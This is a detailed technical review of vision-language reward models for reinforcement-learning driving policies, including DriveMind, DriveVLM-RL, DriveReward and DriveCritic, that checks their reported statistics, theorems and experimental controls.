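The CLIP version's headline driving score of 0.77 on Leaderboard should be read with caution. *Found-RL* defines this score as the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. The CLIP version completed 77 per cent of the route on average, with an average penalty factor of 0.90. It could score 0.77 only if nearly all the penalties fell on drives that ended almost immediately. VMR has almost the same completion and penalty factor, but its score is 0.72. The CLIP figure may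 be a misprint for a score close to VMR's. If so, the bonus has no clear lead over the suggestions.

Both kinds of help also use 1.37 million steps of expert driving that the plain learner did not have. A policy that only imitated recorded driving reached a driving score of 0.36 on Leaderboard, so imitating the recordings cannot replace reinforcement learning. But the fairest comparison for CLIP would be a bonus from an ordinary classifier trained on the same recordings without any text.

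### When the suggested action is wrong

LORD's reward for an image is the same whatever the car does next. If CLIP misjudges the scene, the error doesn't change how the car's immediate options are ranked, and it does harm only through the scenes that follow. When CLIP scores actions instead, a wrong score changes that ranking immediately. This direct effect on the ranking is probably why DQN could learn from the CLIP bonus in 8,000 steps, and it is also why the policy learns CLIP's mistakes so readily.

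In the intersection task, suppose that CLIP wrongly matches a picture to "drive faster", and that speeding up adds q to the probability of a crash. Matching earns 0.36 and a crash costs 5. Leaving aside all other rewards, the policy does better by speeding up whenever

0.36 > 5q

that is, whenever the added risk is below 7.2 per cent. More training doesn't correct this. A policy that has learned from experience exactly how dangerous the action is will still take it, because the total reward is higher. Counting the rewards that a crash forfeits would lower the threshold but not remove it. For *Found-RL*, the same calculation depends on the weight of the bonus, which the paper does not give.

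*Found-RL* identifies this danger in the larger VLM's suggestions. It reduces the weight of VMR during training because a lasting push towards the VLM's action would bias the policy and limit its exploration. AWAG also fades in most runs, and it lets the policy ignore a suggestion that the critic rates below the policy's own choice. The runs with SAC, a weaker learner here, kept AWAG at full strength because the policy collapsed when the guidance faded early. The CLIP bonus formula has neither a fading weight nor a check by the critic.

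In Town 2, guidance from a weaker driver may have made DrQ-v2 worse. InternVL3-1B, the teacher, succeeded on 60 per cent of routes there and plain DrQ-v2 on 77, while the two guided versions of DrQ-v2 fell in between, at 69 and 63. VMR raised SAC's success rate from 7 per cent to 47. Both results would be expected if guidance pulls a policy towards its teacher's level, but AWAG's success rate varied by 21 percentage points between runs, so the drop in DrQ-v2's success rate could be chance.

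A simulator allows a more direct test. Researchers could find moments when a policy trained without the bonus chooses a different action from the one CLIP scores highest. They could then replay each moment once with each action, letting the same policy drive afterward. If the policy's own choice usually leads to a better outcome, the bonus is rewarding the wrong action. AWAG's critic makes a rough version of this comparison during training, which is possible because it learns only from the ordinary reward. If that reward included the CLIP bonus, the critic would also learn to value agreement with CLIP, making it less able to catch CLIP's mistakes.

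## DriveMind and DriveVLM-RL: letting a generative model describe the danger

LORD and VLM-RL compare every image with sentences that their designers wrote before training. One such sentence, "Two cars have collided with each other on the road", doesn't cover cyclists, roadworks or a child at the kerb. CLIP also compares the sentence with a still image, which doesn't show who is moving or where they are heading.

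Two later systems add a generative VLM that supplies new sentences as the traffic changes. In DriveMind, a small model writes a pair of sentences whenever the road looks unfamiliar. In DriveVLM-RL, when a person, cycle or animal comes into view, a larger model processes several camera frames and chooses a sentence that describes the risk. Both systems still use CLIP to score the sentence against a single image, so a more accurate description does not guarantee a more accurate reward.

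### How DriveMind gets new sentences

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) scores each scene against two sentences. The "present" sentence names the current hazard, and the "ideal" sentence describes what should happen instead. At each step, CLIP converts a colour-coded map of the road into a vector. The semantic reward is VLM-RL's contrast score, with the ideal sentence as the positive goal and the present sentence as the negative one.

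To decide when to replace the sentences, the program keeps a list of earlier image vectors and measures the distance from v to the nearest of them:

Δ = min ‖v − v′‖

If the list holds (0, 1) and (1, 0), a picture at (0.6, 0.8) lies 0.63 from the first and 0.89 from the second, so Δ is the smaller distance, 0.63. When Δ exceeds a threshold, a generative VLM writes a new pair. The threshold is a high quantile of the distances measured during a warm-up phase. In a typical drive, the program called the VLM about once every 100 steps.

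The distance measures how unfamiliar a scene is, not how dangerous it is. Wasif and colleagues concede that a fixed threshold may miss hazards that develop slowly. Their pseudocode can also leave outdated sentences in use. Suppose a car merges in front, and the VLM writes "Merging car enters lane, crash hazard." The car then leaves, and the road looks as it did a minute earlier. Since that view is already on the list, the program keeps the sentences written for the merge and scores the empty road against them. The policy doesn't observe which sentences are in use, so it can get different rewards for what looks like the same situation.

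SmolVLM-256M, a model with 256 million parameters, generates the two sentences. It learns to reproduce sample answers from GPT-4o-mini, a larger OpenAI model, each of which contains an explanation and the two sentences. It is instructed to give a "brief description of current risk", so it has to name a risk even on a quiet street.

One sample pair is "Car ahead brakes suddenly, risking crash" and "Brake smoothly to keep safe distance." The explanation mentions a red hatchback and flashing brake lights, but a colour-coded map of lanes and vehicles shows neither. These samples may be illustrations written for the paper, but if a model produced them from such maps, it invented those details. The ideal sentence also describes an action that a still map cannot show, which is an example of the dynamic blindness described in *Found-RL*.

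### DriveMind's full reward

The reward has four parts:

r = r_task + ρ₁ · (speed · centre · angle · stability) + ρ₂ · ½ (cos(v, ideal) − cos(v, present)) + λ · cos(v̂, ideal)

The first is an ordinary task reward, such as progress along the route. The second multiplies four measures of the car's driving, much as VLM-RL does. The third is CLIP's contrast. In the fourth, a small neural network called a world model predicts the next image vector v̂ from the current one and the car's action. This rewards actions that should make the next image match the ideal sentence more closely. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 1, and λ is 0.05.

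Wasif and colleagues describe the product as a hard safety veto because it falls to zero when any of its factors does. But the other three parts of the reward are added to the product, so they still count when it is zero. A car that leaves its lane loses at most 1 per step and can still receive reward from CLIP. That is a strong incentive to stay in the lane, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The paper calls the framework "provably safer" but offers no proof.

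### What the CARLA results can show

The policy trained and drove in Town 2. The table adds VLM-RL, as listed in the same paper, to the versions of DriveMind:

| Version | Speed (km/h) | Route completion | Collision speed (km/h) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMind | 19.4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Without the world model | 19.2 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Without CLIP's contrast | 17.6 | 0.82 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
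| Without the vehicle terms | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 |
| VLM-RL (fixed sentences) | 19.3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The distances match VLM-RL's ten test routes. With three training runs, DriveMind would have succeeded on 29 of 30 drives and VLM-RL on 28, so the claimed lead of more than 4 per cent would be a difference of one drive.

Even that comparison is doubtful. Wasif and colleagues say they evaluated every rival on the same hardware and software. Yet their figures for VLM-RL, REvolve and LORD-Speed match those in the VLM-RL paper, down to the standard deviation of 0.24 in REvolve's success rate. Newly trained policies would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so they probably compared DriveMind with results from an earlier experiment.

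No variant replaced the generated sentences with fixed ones and kept the rest of DriveMind, so the effect of generating them is unknown. The variant without CLIP's contrast is more informative because it comes close to the run that VLM-RL lacked. It succeeded on about 20 of 30 drives. If the drives were independent, chance would produce a gap that large between it and the full DriveMind less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the contrast averaged +0.13 per step in Town 2, so removing it also removed a small bonus for surviving. Replacing the contrast with a constant 0.13 would separate the two effects. The paper also doesn't explain what sets the target speed in the vehicle terms, and if CLIP does, this variant still used CLIP.

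Without the vehicle terms, the car hardly moved, even though it still had the task reward. This fits the earlier finding that image-text scores do little to make a car drive.

The "near-zero collisions" in the abstract refer to collision speed on short test routes. At the end of training, the car still collided in about 75 per cent of episodes, compared with 68 per cent for VLM-RL, though it also completed more routes per episode.

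### The dash-cam test

Wasif and colleagues also converted 10,000 dash-cam frames from BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, to colour-coded maps. They computed the semantic reward for each and compared the distribution of scores with the one from CARLA. The average score was 0.130 in CARLA and 0.118 on the real frames. The Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in scores that would turn one distribution into the other, was 0.028, about a third of the scores' standard deviation. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.105.

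The paper calls these values low and concludes that the reward transfers to real roads. But the share of negative scores rose from 12 to 22.6 per cent, which accounts for essentially the whole Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap. The real roads may have been more dangerous, or the score may have worked less well there. The test cannot show which, because the frames have no human labels.

Similar distributions would also prove little, because shuffling the 10,000 scores among the frames, so that a near miss got the score of an empty street, would leave both statistics unchanged. The test used separate still frames and no car drove in it, so it provides no evidence about how a policy trained in CARLA would behave on a real road.

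### DriveVLM-RL: a detector and ten sentences

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as VLM-RL, handles timing differently. It keeps the two fixed sentences, scores them against an overhead view at every step, and adds a second score based on the front camera.

First, YOLOv8, a fast object detector, searches the camera image for 11 classes: people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal, including elephants and giraffes. If it finds none, the second score is 0. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL, a generative VLM with 4 billion parameters, receives a short sequence of recent frames and returns a sentence about the risk. CLIP then compares the latest frame with this sentence and with the fixed clear-road sentence. With p as the similarity to the clear-road sentence and d as the similarity to Qwen3-VL's sentence, the dynamic score is

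dynamic = g · (0.5 · p − 0.5 · d)

where g is 1 when the detector has found something and 0 otherwise. The program adds this to the fixed-sentence score, clips the sum (the paper suggests limits of −0.1 and 0.2) and stretches it to run from 0 to 1. The result sets a target speed, which enters a product with lane position, heading and stability, as in VLM-RL. A collision brings a large negative reward.

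On quiet roads, the detector avoids most calls to Qwen3-VL. In four sample episodes, it triggered calls on between 11 and 66 per cent of frames. These calls are slow, so a parallel process fills in the rewards for stored steps while the car keeps driving. The finished policy uses none of these models. Cars, vans and trucks don't trigger calls, so the reward for a car cutting in comes from a still image and two fixed sentences, as in VLM-RL.

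According to the main text, Qwen3-VL can produce new descriptions, but the prompt in the appendix lists ten sentences and instructs the model to copy exactly one. Six of them put a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle either "directly ahead on the road" or "crossing the road ahead". Three others mention a construction zone, an obstacle and an animal respectively, and the last is "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles". If the model's selection matches none of these, the program searches the whole response for one of them, and could pick up a sentence that the response mentions but rules out.

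### Why a true sentence can cost more than a false one

The formula subtracts the similarity between the sentence and the picture, which measures how well the sentence describes the scene, not how serious the described risk is. In an illustration with invented similarities, the fixed-sentence score is −0.01 throughout, which would give a target of 30 per cent of maximum speed with the gate closed.

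| Scene | Sentence chosen | p | d | Dynamic score | Target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian crossing ahead | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 17% |
| Pedestrian waiting on the pavement | Pedestrian directly ahead on the road | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 20% |
| Pedestrian crossing | Road clear | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.005 | 28% |
| Distant pedestrian, clear road | Road clear | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.005 | 28% |
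| Distant pedestrian, clear road | Animal on the road | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.03 | 40% |

The correct warning in the first row slows the car, as intended. But in the last row, a hallucinated animal raises the target speed above what it would be if the model had correctly reported a clear road, because the picture doesn't look like an animal on a road.

The second row concerns Huang and colleagues' motivating example, in which a pedestrian on the sidewalk requires a different response from one stepping onto the road. But none of the ten sentences describes someone on a sidewalk, so Qwen3-VL has to choose between calling the road clear and placing the person on it. The prompt tells it to choose the clear-road sentence when every detected object is more than 50 metres away, but has no similar rule for people beside the road.

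The reward also loses much of the information about movement. Seeing several frames may help Qwen3-VL recognise that a pedestrian is crossing rather than standing still, but the two sentences affect the reward only through their similarity to the latest frame. If that frame matches "directly ahead" as well as it matches "crossing", choosing one phrase over the other doesn't change the reward.

The published case studies don't show how often these errors occur. In three simulated scenes with a cyclist, the dynamic score drops sharply when the gate opens, but all three contain a real hazard. In one, a parked vehicle blocks the lane while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. The fourth scene has no people or cyclists, so the gate stays closed. A scene with a pedestrian walking safely along the pavement would better test whether the score responds to danger or just to the presence of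 a person.

In a recording from a real car, the gate opens for an object that Qwen3-VL describes as "An obstacle is on the road", and the score drops. Obstacles are not among the 11 classes, so under the published rule the gate should have opened only if the detector reported, correctly or not, a person, cycle or animal.

### What the proofs establish

One theorem in *DriveVLM-RL* shows that the fixed-sentence score ranks all states consistently. If state A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A scores at least as high as C. Any numerical score has this property, including a count of the red pixels in the picture, so the theorem doesn't show that safer states score higher.

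A second theorem concerns the information that the gate preserves. Let R be the reward that Qwen3-VL's sentence would produce in a safety-critical scene, and ρ the share of such scenes in which the detector opens the gate. The theorem states that

average of (g · R) ≥ ρ · average of R

It assumes that R is never negative and that its average in the detected scenes is at least as high as in all critical scenes. Under these assumptions, a detector with 90 per cent recall would preserve at least 90 per cent of the signal. But the dynamic score is meant to be a penalty, and it is clearly negative in the case studies.

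With negative values, the inequality no longer limits the loss. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of the scenes, each with a score of −0.03, and misses the most dangerous 10 per cent, each with a score of −0.08. The average over all scenes is −0.035, and ρ times this is −0.0315. The gated average is −0.027, which satisfies the inequality even though the gate has discarded 23 per cent of the total penalty. The assumption about averages holds here because the detector missed the worst scenes.

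The third theorem applies a standard result about the training algorithm. Because the reward is bounded, each update should increase the policy's total reward, apart from some approximation error. This result is useful only to the extent that the reward measures good driving.

### Fewer violent collisions, but more of them

Huang and colleagues made the traffic harder than in VLM-RL, adding 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars. They retrained the rival methods in this setting and tested each on ten routes in Town 2, with three training runs. If each run drove each route once, the published averages convert to these counts:

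| Method | Successes | Collisions | Failures without a collision | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 17 of 30 | 6 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Chen-SAC | 15 of 30 | 15 | 0 | 16.04 |
| VLM-RL | 12 of 30 | 3 | 15 | 10.09 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 12 of 30 | 18 | 0 | 6.05 |
| REvolve | 12 of 30 | 18 | 0 | 10.33 |

VLM-RL had succeeded on 93 per cent of routes when the only other road users were cars. Here it succeeded on 40 per cent, mostly because it got stuck or left its lane. DriveVLM-RL had far fewer of these failures but twice as many collisions. It succeeded on 17 routes and VLM-RL on 12, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30 per cent of the time.

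DriveVLM-RL's headline result is an 83 per cent fall in collision speed, from VLM-RL's 10.09 kilometres per hour to 1.75. It is based on nine collisions, and the published standard deviations suggest that the two averages were calculated differently. The published collision figures fit only 0, 1 and 5 collisions in DriveVLM-RL's three runs and 0, 1 and 2 in VLM-RL's, so each method had one run without a collision. DriveVLM-RL's collision speed varies so much between runs that its average must count that run as 0. VLM-RL's average cannot, because its standard deviation would then be at least 8.7 rather than the published 5.93. Using the same calculation for both gives a fall of about 74 per cent, from 6.7 to 1.75 if runs without a collision count as 0, or from 10.1 to 2.6 if they are excluded. That is still a large difference, but one run accounts for nearly all of DriveVLM-RL's collision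 speed, so three more runs could change the figure considerably.

The training results cover much more driving, but they are mixed. DriveVLM-RL had a collision in 19 per cent of episodes and covered 1,347 metres per episode, compared with 41 per cent and 807 metres for VLM-RL. But its reported collisions per kilometre were slightly worse, at 1.61 against 1.50. Both per-kilometre figures are far higher than the collision rates and distances imply, as in the VLM-RL paper. DriveVLM-RL's lower share of episodes with a collision could come partly from the large collision penalty, which was not in VLM-RL's original reward. It is unclear from the paper whether the retrained VLM-RL had the penalty too.

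### Training without a collision penalty

Huang and colleagues then removed the penalty for collisions to find out whether the semantic score alone could teach a car to avoid them. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle also no longer ended the episode, but hitting a car or other vehicle still did.

As under VLM-RL's original reward, a crash that ends the episode costs the car all its later rewards. At 0.6 per step, discounted by a common factor of 0.99, that loss is about 60. The vehicle results therefore don't show what a policy learns from semantics alone. The results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles come much closer:

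| Method | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Episodes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle hit | Such hits over all of training | Distance per episode (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 27% | 476 ± 176 | 865 |
| VLM-RL | 17% | 34% | 608 ± 35 | 1,024 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 81% | 33% | 556 ± 11 | 1,390 |

DriveVLM-RL hit the fewest people and cycles, but its total varied so much between runs that chance alone would produce a gap this large between it and VLM-RL about 30 per cent of the time. ChatScene, whose hand-written reward uses no VLM, hit someone in only a slightly larger share of episodes than DriveVLM-RL did.

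After adjusting for distance, the ranking depends on the calculation. Dividing the share of episodes with a hit by the distance per episode gives ChatScene the lower rate, at 0.24 per kilometre against 0.32 for DriveVLM-RL. Dividing total hits by average speed puts DriveVLM-RL about 40 per cent below ChatScene, assuming all three trained for the same number of steps. Either way, a policy that hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle in 27 per cent of its episodes hasn't learned to avoid them, and the paper's claim of low collision rates "through semantic risk reasoning alone" is too strong.

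The reward formula may explain why. When a pedestrian appears, the target speed drops, and the car earns more reward by slowing to match it. Without the penalty, no part of the reward depends on whether the car hits anyone, so a car that hits the pedestrian at the target speed still gets the full speed term. The car therefore learns to slow down near people but not to avoid hitting them.

The test results fit this account. When trained without a penalty, DriveVLM-RL had 6 collisions in 30 drives, VLM-RL had 4 and ChatScene had 16. DriveVLM-RL's average collision speed was only 0.69 kilometres per hour, compared with 4.59 for VLM-RL and 3.91 for ChatScene. Its cars had usually almost stopped by the time of contact, which would make a collision much less dangerous for anyone they hit.

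### Other towns and empty roads

The policies with the normal penalty also drove in four unfamiliar towns. In 120 drives each, DriveVLM-RL succeeded 7 times, VLM-RL 8 times and ChatScene 17 times. DriveVLM-RL had the lowest collision speed in every town, averaging 4.9 kilometres per hour against about 11 for each of the others. But it had 34 collisions to VLM-RL's 27, and its other 79 drives ended with neither a success nor a collision.

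Such failures also occurred in Town 2 on roads without other vehicles, where DriveVLM-RL had no collisions but completed only 70 per cent of the routes, compared with 90 per cent for ChatScene. One possible reason is the wider band for the semantic score. In VLM-RL, a parked car earned a third of the speed term at a score of −0.01. With limits of −0.1 and 0.2, it earns 70 per cent, so the policy loses much less by standing still. This is a guess, because the paper gives these limits only as an example, and the car's average training speed of 23 kilometres per hour suggests that the actual limits or scores were different.

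In dense traffic, with 40 vehicles, DriveVLM-RL had the most successful drives and the fewest collisions. It succeeded on 10 of 30 drives and had 9 collisions, while VLM-RL had 8 successes and 15 collisions.

### How much the description contributes

Huang and colleagues tested several variants, each with a single training run. When Qwen3-VL judged every frame instead of only those that passed the detector, success fell from 57 to 30 per cent. They attribute this to false warnings on clear roads and to delays in calculating the rewards. Their example of a false warning, "A vehicle might suddenly appear", isn't one of the ten permitted sentences. Under the formula, a warning that doesn't fit the picture could also have raised the target speed, so the errors may have trained the car towards the wrong behaviour as well as adding noise.

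The success rate was 43 per cent with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 60 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter version. The improvement is plausible, since a better model should choose the right sentence more often. But one run tested once on ten routes can only produce multiples of 10 per cent, so the 43 per cent figure must come from a different procedure, which the paper doesn't describe.

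Another variant used only the two semantic scores, without speed, lane or heading terms. Its car succeeded on 40 per cent of routes. The paper attributes the failures to the agent's ability to earn reward by remaining nearly stationary, but the car averaged 14.0 kilometres per hour, almost the same as the full system's 14.5. In DriveMind, by contrast, removing the vehicle terms did leave the car nearly stationary, at 0.58 kilometres per hour.

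A simpler system could lower the target speed by a fixed amount whenever the detector finds a person or cycle within a certain distance. It would need neither Qwen3-VL nor a second CLIP score, and it could not speed the car up because of an animal that isn't there. Huang and colleagues did not train such a policy, but comparing it with DriveVLM-RL would show whether describing the danger adds anything to detecting it.

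## DriveReward and DriveCritic: models trained to grade or compare driving

The systems described so far mostly build a driving reward around the output of a general-purpose VLM. Another approach is to use graded examples to train the VLM itself to judge driving. Its judgments depend heavily on where the grades come from. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took most of the grades for *DriveReward* from a simulator's rules. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) built *DriveCritic* to agree with people where such rules go wrong.

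DriveReward and DriveCritic evaluate a trajectory, the path a car plans to follow over the next few seconds, whereas LORD and VLM-RL score only the current scene.

### What the rule-based score misses

Both teams work with NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real driving. A program replaces the car's recorded path with a candidate trajectory and checks it against the measured positions of other vehicles and the map. Other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the candidate does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

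PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress compared with a reference planner, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. A path with a progress score of 0.8 and 1 on every other term gets a total score of (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. If the path ends in a collision that sets NC to 0, its total score is 0.

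An extended version, EPDMS, adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Song and colleagues used it to score the trained drivers who made the recordings. The drivers averaged only 0.90 on the test recordings, and their lowest sub-scores were for progress and lane keeping, both 0.87. The lane-keeping score drops to 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, so a driver who swings out around a stopped van can score 0. A driver who slows down for a good reason loses marks for progress. Some of the lost marks may reflect poor driving, but the examples Song and colleagues inspected often showed sensible choices.

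Chen and colleagues object instead that the rules need the exact position of every vehicle and road edge, which ordinary driving video does not provide. A model that could estimate the score from a camera image would allow reinforcement learning on far more recordings.

### Labels from rules, a person and other models

DriveReward's training set has to contain bad driving, which recordings of competent drivers rarely show. For each recorded moment, Chen and colleagues therefore collected several trajectories, many of them wrong for the scene: the one the driver took, others from a library of past movements, and some from automatic planners. *SafeVL*, which uses a VLM to classify driving video as safe or unsafe, also lists the scarcity of unsafe examples as an obstacle.

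The NAVSIM program then computed the five PDMS sub-scores. Another rule checked whether the car followed its navigation command by measuring the sideways distance between the trajectory's endpoint and the human driver's. For legality, the team asked Qwen3.5-35B, a much larger VLM, whether the car ran a red light (score 0), crossed a solid line (0.5) or did neither (1). To help it, they drew the trajectory onto the image and marked any collision or departure from the road that the rules had found. Qwen3.5 also wrote an explanation of the scores, which became part of the training data.

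No person rated any of these trajectories. DriveReward instead uses rules for most criteria and another VLM, Qwen3.5, to judge legality. If Qwen3.5 misses a red light, DriveReward learns the same error.

Song and colleagues tried to copy human preferences instead. They built 5,730 pairs, each with the human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a fixed library, and chose cases that EPDMS seemed likely to misjudge. In the first type of pair, one trajectory left its lane but made more progress than the other, which stayed in its lane. The human left the lane in most of these pairs, but the team included some where the alternative did, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the lane departure. In the second type, the human drove more slowly than the alternative, and the two scored equally on everything else.

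The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded scenes that were too ambiguous. Nobody labelled the 4,564 training pairs by hand. For the 2,626 that involve lane keeping, the team assumed that the human's trajectory was better. GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938 using instructions based on the author's guideline. With the same instructions, it agreed with the author on 82 per cent of the test pairs about progress. The trained model therefore learned one person's preferences indirectly, through GPT-5, along with a general preference for what the recorded driver did.

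### How accurately DriveReward grades a trajectory

DriveReward-1B is a one-billion-parameter version of InternVL3. It receives the front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the trajectory's coordinates. It writes a short analysis of what would happen, then the predicted sub-scores, all as ordinary text. A program computes the reward from these sub-scores using the PDMS formula.

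A single image shows depth only indirectly, which makes it hard to tell whether a list of coordinates crosses the edge of the road. Chen and colleagues therefore added a training target from VGGT, a model trained to recover three-dimensional geometry from images. DriveReward produces extra features, and a small network converts them to VGGT's format. Training reduces the squared difference between the converted features and VGGT's own, so DriveReward learns spatial layout without layout annotations.

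The team tested the model on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test recordings. The second column gives the best result on each measure among six general VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The third gives the results for a plain InternVL3-1B fine-tuned on the DriveReward data.

| Measure | Best general VLM | Fine-tuned InternVL3-1B | DriveReward-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, accuracy | 64.2% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
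| Drivable area, accuracy | 63.9% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Command, accuracy | 80.1% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Legality, accuracy | 80.6% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Progress, average error | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Training clearly matters more than size within this range, though the comparison omits the 35-billion-parameter model that supplied the legality labels.

Written reasoning contributed most. Without it, accuracy on collisions fell to 71.3 per cent and the average error in progress rose to 0.42. The geometric target made much less difference. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on collisions and 0.4 on the drivable area, the problem Chen and colleagues gave as the reason for adding it. The drivable-area difference is only 18 trajectories in 5,000 samples, so there is little evidence that the model needed the target.

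The two most accurate scores are the least informative. Few trajectories in the training data break the traffic rules, and if the test set is similar, a model that labelled every trajectory legal would score well. The 97.6 per cent also measures how often the model agrees with Qwen3.5, not how often it applies the traffic rules correctly.

DriveReward is weakest on collisions and road departures, where mistakes matter most. It misjudges each in about one in five trajectories, so it gets both right in 62 to 81 per cent of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. Because the formula multiplies these two scores, a missed collision can turn a reward of 0 into 0.92, and a false alarm can do the reverse. Chen and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which does not separate missed collisions from false alarms. A policy could learn to exploit missed collisions, whereas false alarms would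 mainly make it too cautious.

### What policies learned from the predicted score

Chen and colleagues then used DriveReward to train policies. Each policy first learned to imitate recorded driving. In the reinforcement learning stage, it proposed trajectories and received DriveReward's predicted PDMS as the reward. The team evaluated the trained policies with the real rules rather than DriveReward's predictions.

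Training on the predicted reward raised the average PDMS (out of 100) on NAVSIM from 80.8 to 82.2 for a 2-billion-parameter policy and from 85.6 to 86.8 for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Training the same policies directly on the rule-based score raised it to 83.3 and 87.9, so the gains from the predicted reward were a little over half as large.

Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, is a harder test because the policy has to live with the consequences of its own driving. DriveReward had learned only from real recordings, yet its scores still helped:

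| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| With predicted PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| With rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| With rule-based PDMS and predicted command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

This is good evidence that a learned judge can improve driving it did not see in training, although the paper reports no repeated runs.

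The comfort score fell by more than half, but it fell further when the exact rules supplied the reward, so DriveReward's errors are not the main reason. Chen and colleagues note that nearly every trajectory in their benchmark has a perfect comfort score. A sub-score that hardly varies does little to train a policy to drive smoothly, whether a rule or a VLM computes it.

The last row appears to show that DriveReward's judgments of commands and legality add something to the rules. The combined formula is

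NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C + 2 · CF + 2 · LG) / 16

where CF and LG are the predicted command and legality scores. These terms also reduce the weight of progress from 5/12 to 5/16, which could make the policy more careful even if both were always 1. Take the earlier trajectory with a progress score of 0.8, and suppose that a bolder one would raise this to 0.9. Under the original formula, the bolder trajectory has the higher expected reward as long as its added risk of collision is below 4.3 per cent. With two constant terms, the limit is 3.2 per cent. On NAVSIM, the combined reward did produce slightly fewer collisions and slightly less progress for all three policies tested. Training with CF and LG fixed at 1 would show how much of this came from the model's judgment.

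A smaller experiment shows more about where the errors occur. AdaThinkDrive, an existing driving model, produced four trajectories for each scene, and DriveReward chose the one with the highest predicted score. Its choices raised the average PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5, while perfect choices would have raised it to 93.0.

| Measure | AdaThinkDrive alone | Chosen by DriveReward | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
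| Progress | 84.4 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| No collision | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| Drivable area | 97.8 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Time to collision | 95.2 | 94.1 | 97.2 |

DriveReward's choices achieved most of the possible gain in progress, but they were slightly less safe than AdaThinkDrive's ordinary output on all three safety measures. The model can mostly tell how far a trajectory goes from the coordinates in the prompt, but it has to judge from the image whether the trajectory hits something. When four plans from a competent planner are nearly alike, errors about collisions may lead it to choose the fastest.

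Choosing the highest of four scores also optimises against the model, but only mildly compared with training a policy on its scores. Chen and colleagues measured DriveReward's accuracy on a fixed set of trajectories, not on the ones the policies learned to produce. They could score the same policy outputs with both DriveReward and the rules at intervals during training. A widening gap between the scores would reveal exploitation even while both were still rising.

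### Agreement with one person's choices

DriveCritic only picks the better of two trajectories. It is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and its inputs are three joined camera views, overhead maps with the two trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the rule-based scores for progress and lane keeping. Song and colleagues first trained it on 1,100 pairs for which GPT-5 had written out the reasoning after being given the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning on the training pairs, rewarding the model when its choice matched the label and its answer followed the required format.

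| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without this training | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Ordinary image classifier | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

The classifier learned from the same pairs without a language model, which makes it the kind of control that CLIP-RLDrive lacked. Before the reinforcement learning stage, DriveCritic only matched the classifier, at 64.5 per cent. With reinforcement learning but no written examples, the VLM scored 46.4 per cent.

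EPDMS does worse than chance because Song and colleagues picked scenes where they expected it to fail. In the 503 test pairs about progress, the two trajectories differ only in their progress score, so EPDMS always ranks the faster one higher. The annotator preferred the faster one in 199 of those pairs. The 41.4 per cent is a poor guide to how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary traffic.

Always choosing the human driver's trajectory would give 78.2 per cent agreement with the annotator, slightly more than DriveCritic's 76 per cent. The annotator preferred the human's trajectory in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs and 304 of the 503 progress pairs. DriveCritic isn't told which trajectory is the human's, but it may be able to recognise it because the library's alternatives look different, and it was rewarded for picking the human's on more than half of its training pairs.

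Song and colleagues do not give separate results for the two types of pair, so DriveCritic's overall accuracy could reflect very different ways of judging. If it picked the human's trajectory in every lane-keeping pair, it would need only 55 per cent accuracy on the progress pairs to reach its total. If it matched GPT-5's 82 per cent on the progress pairs, it would need about 71 per cent on the lane-keeping pairs. Its accuracy on the 254 test pairs in which the annotator rejected the human's trajectory would show whether it had learned to evaluate driving or to recognise the recorded driver.

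Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed DriveCritic's choice in 18 per cent of pairs but barely changed its overall accuracy. It agreed with the annotator in both orders for about 67 per cent of pairs and disagreed in both for about 15 per cent, as calculated from the published rates. Anyone using it to produce a reward could query it in both orders and ignore pairs in which the answers conflict.

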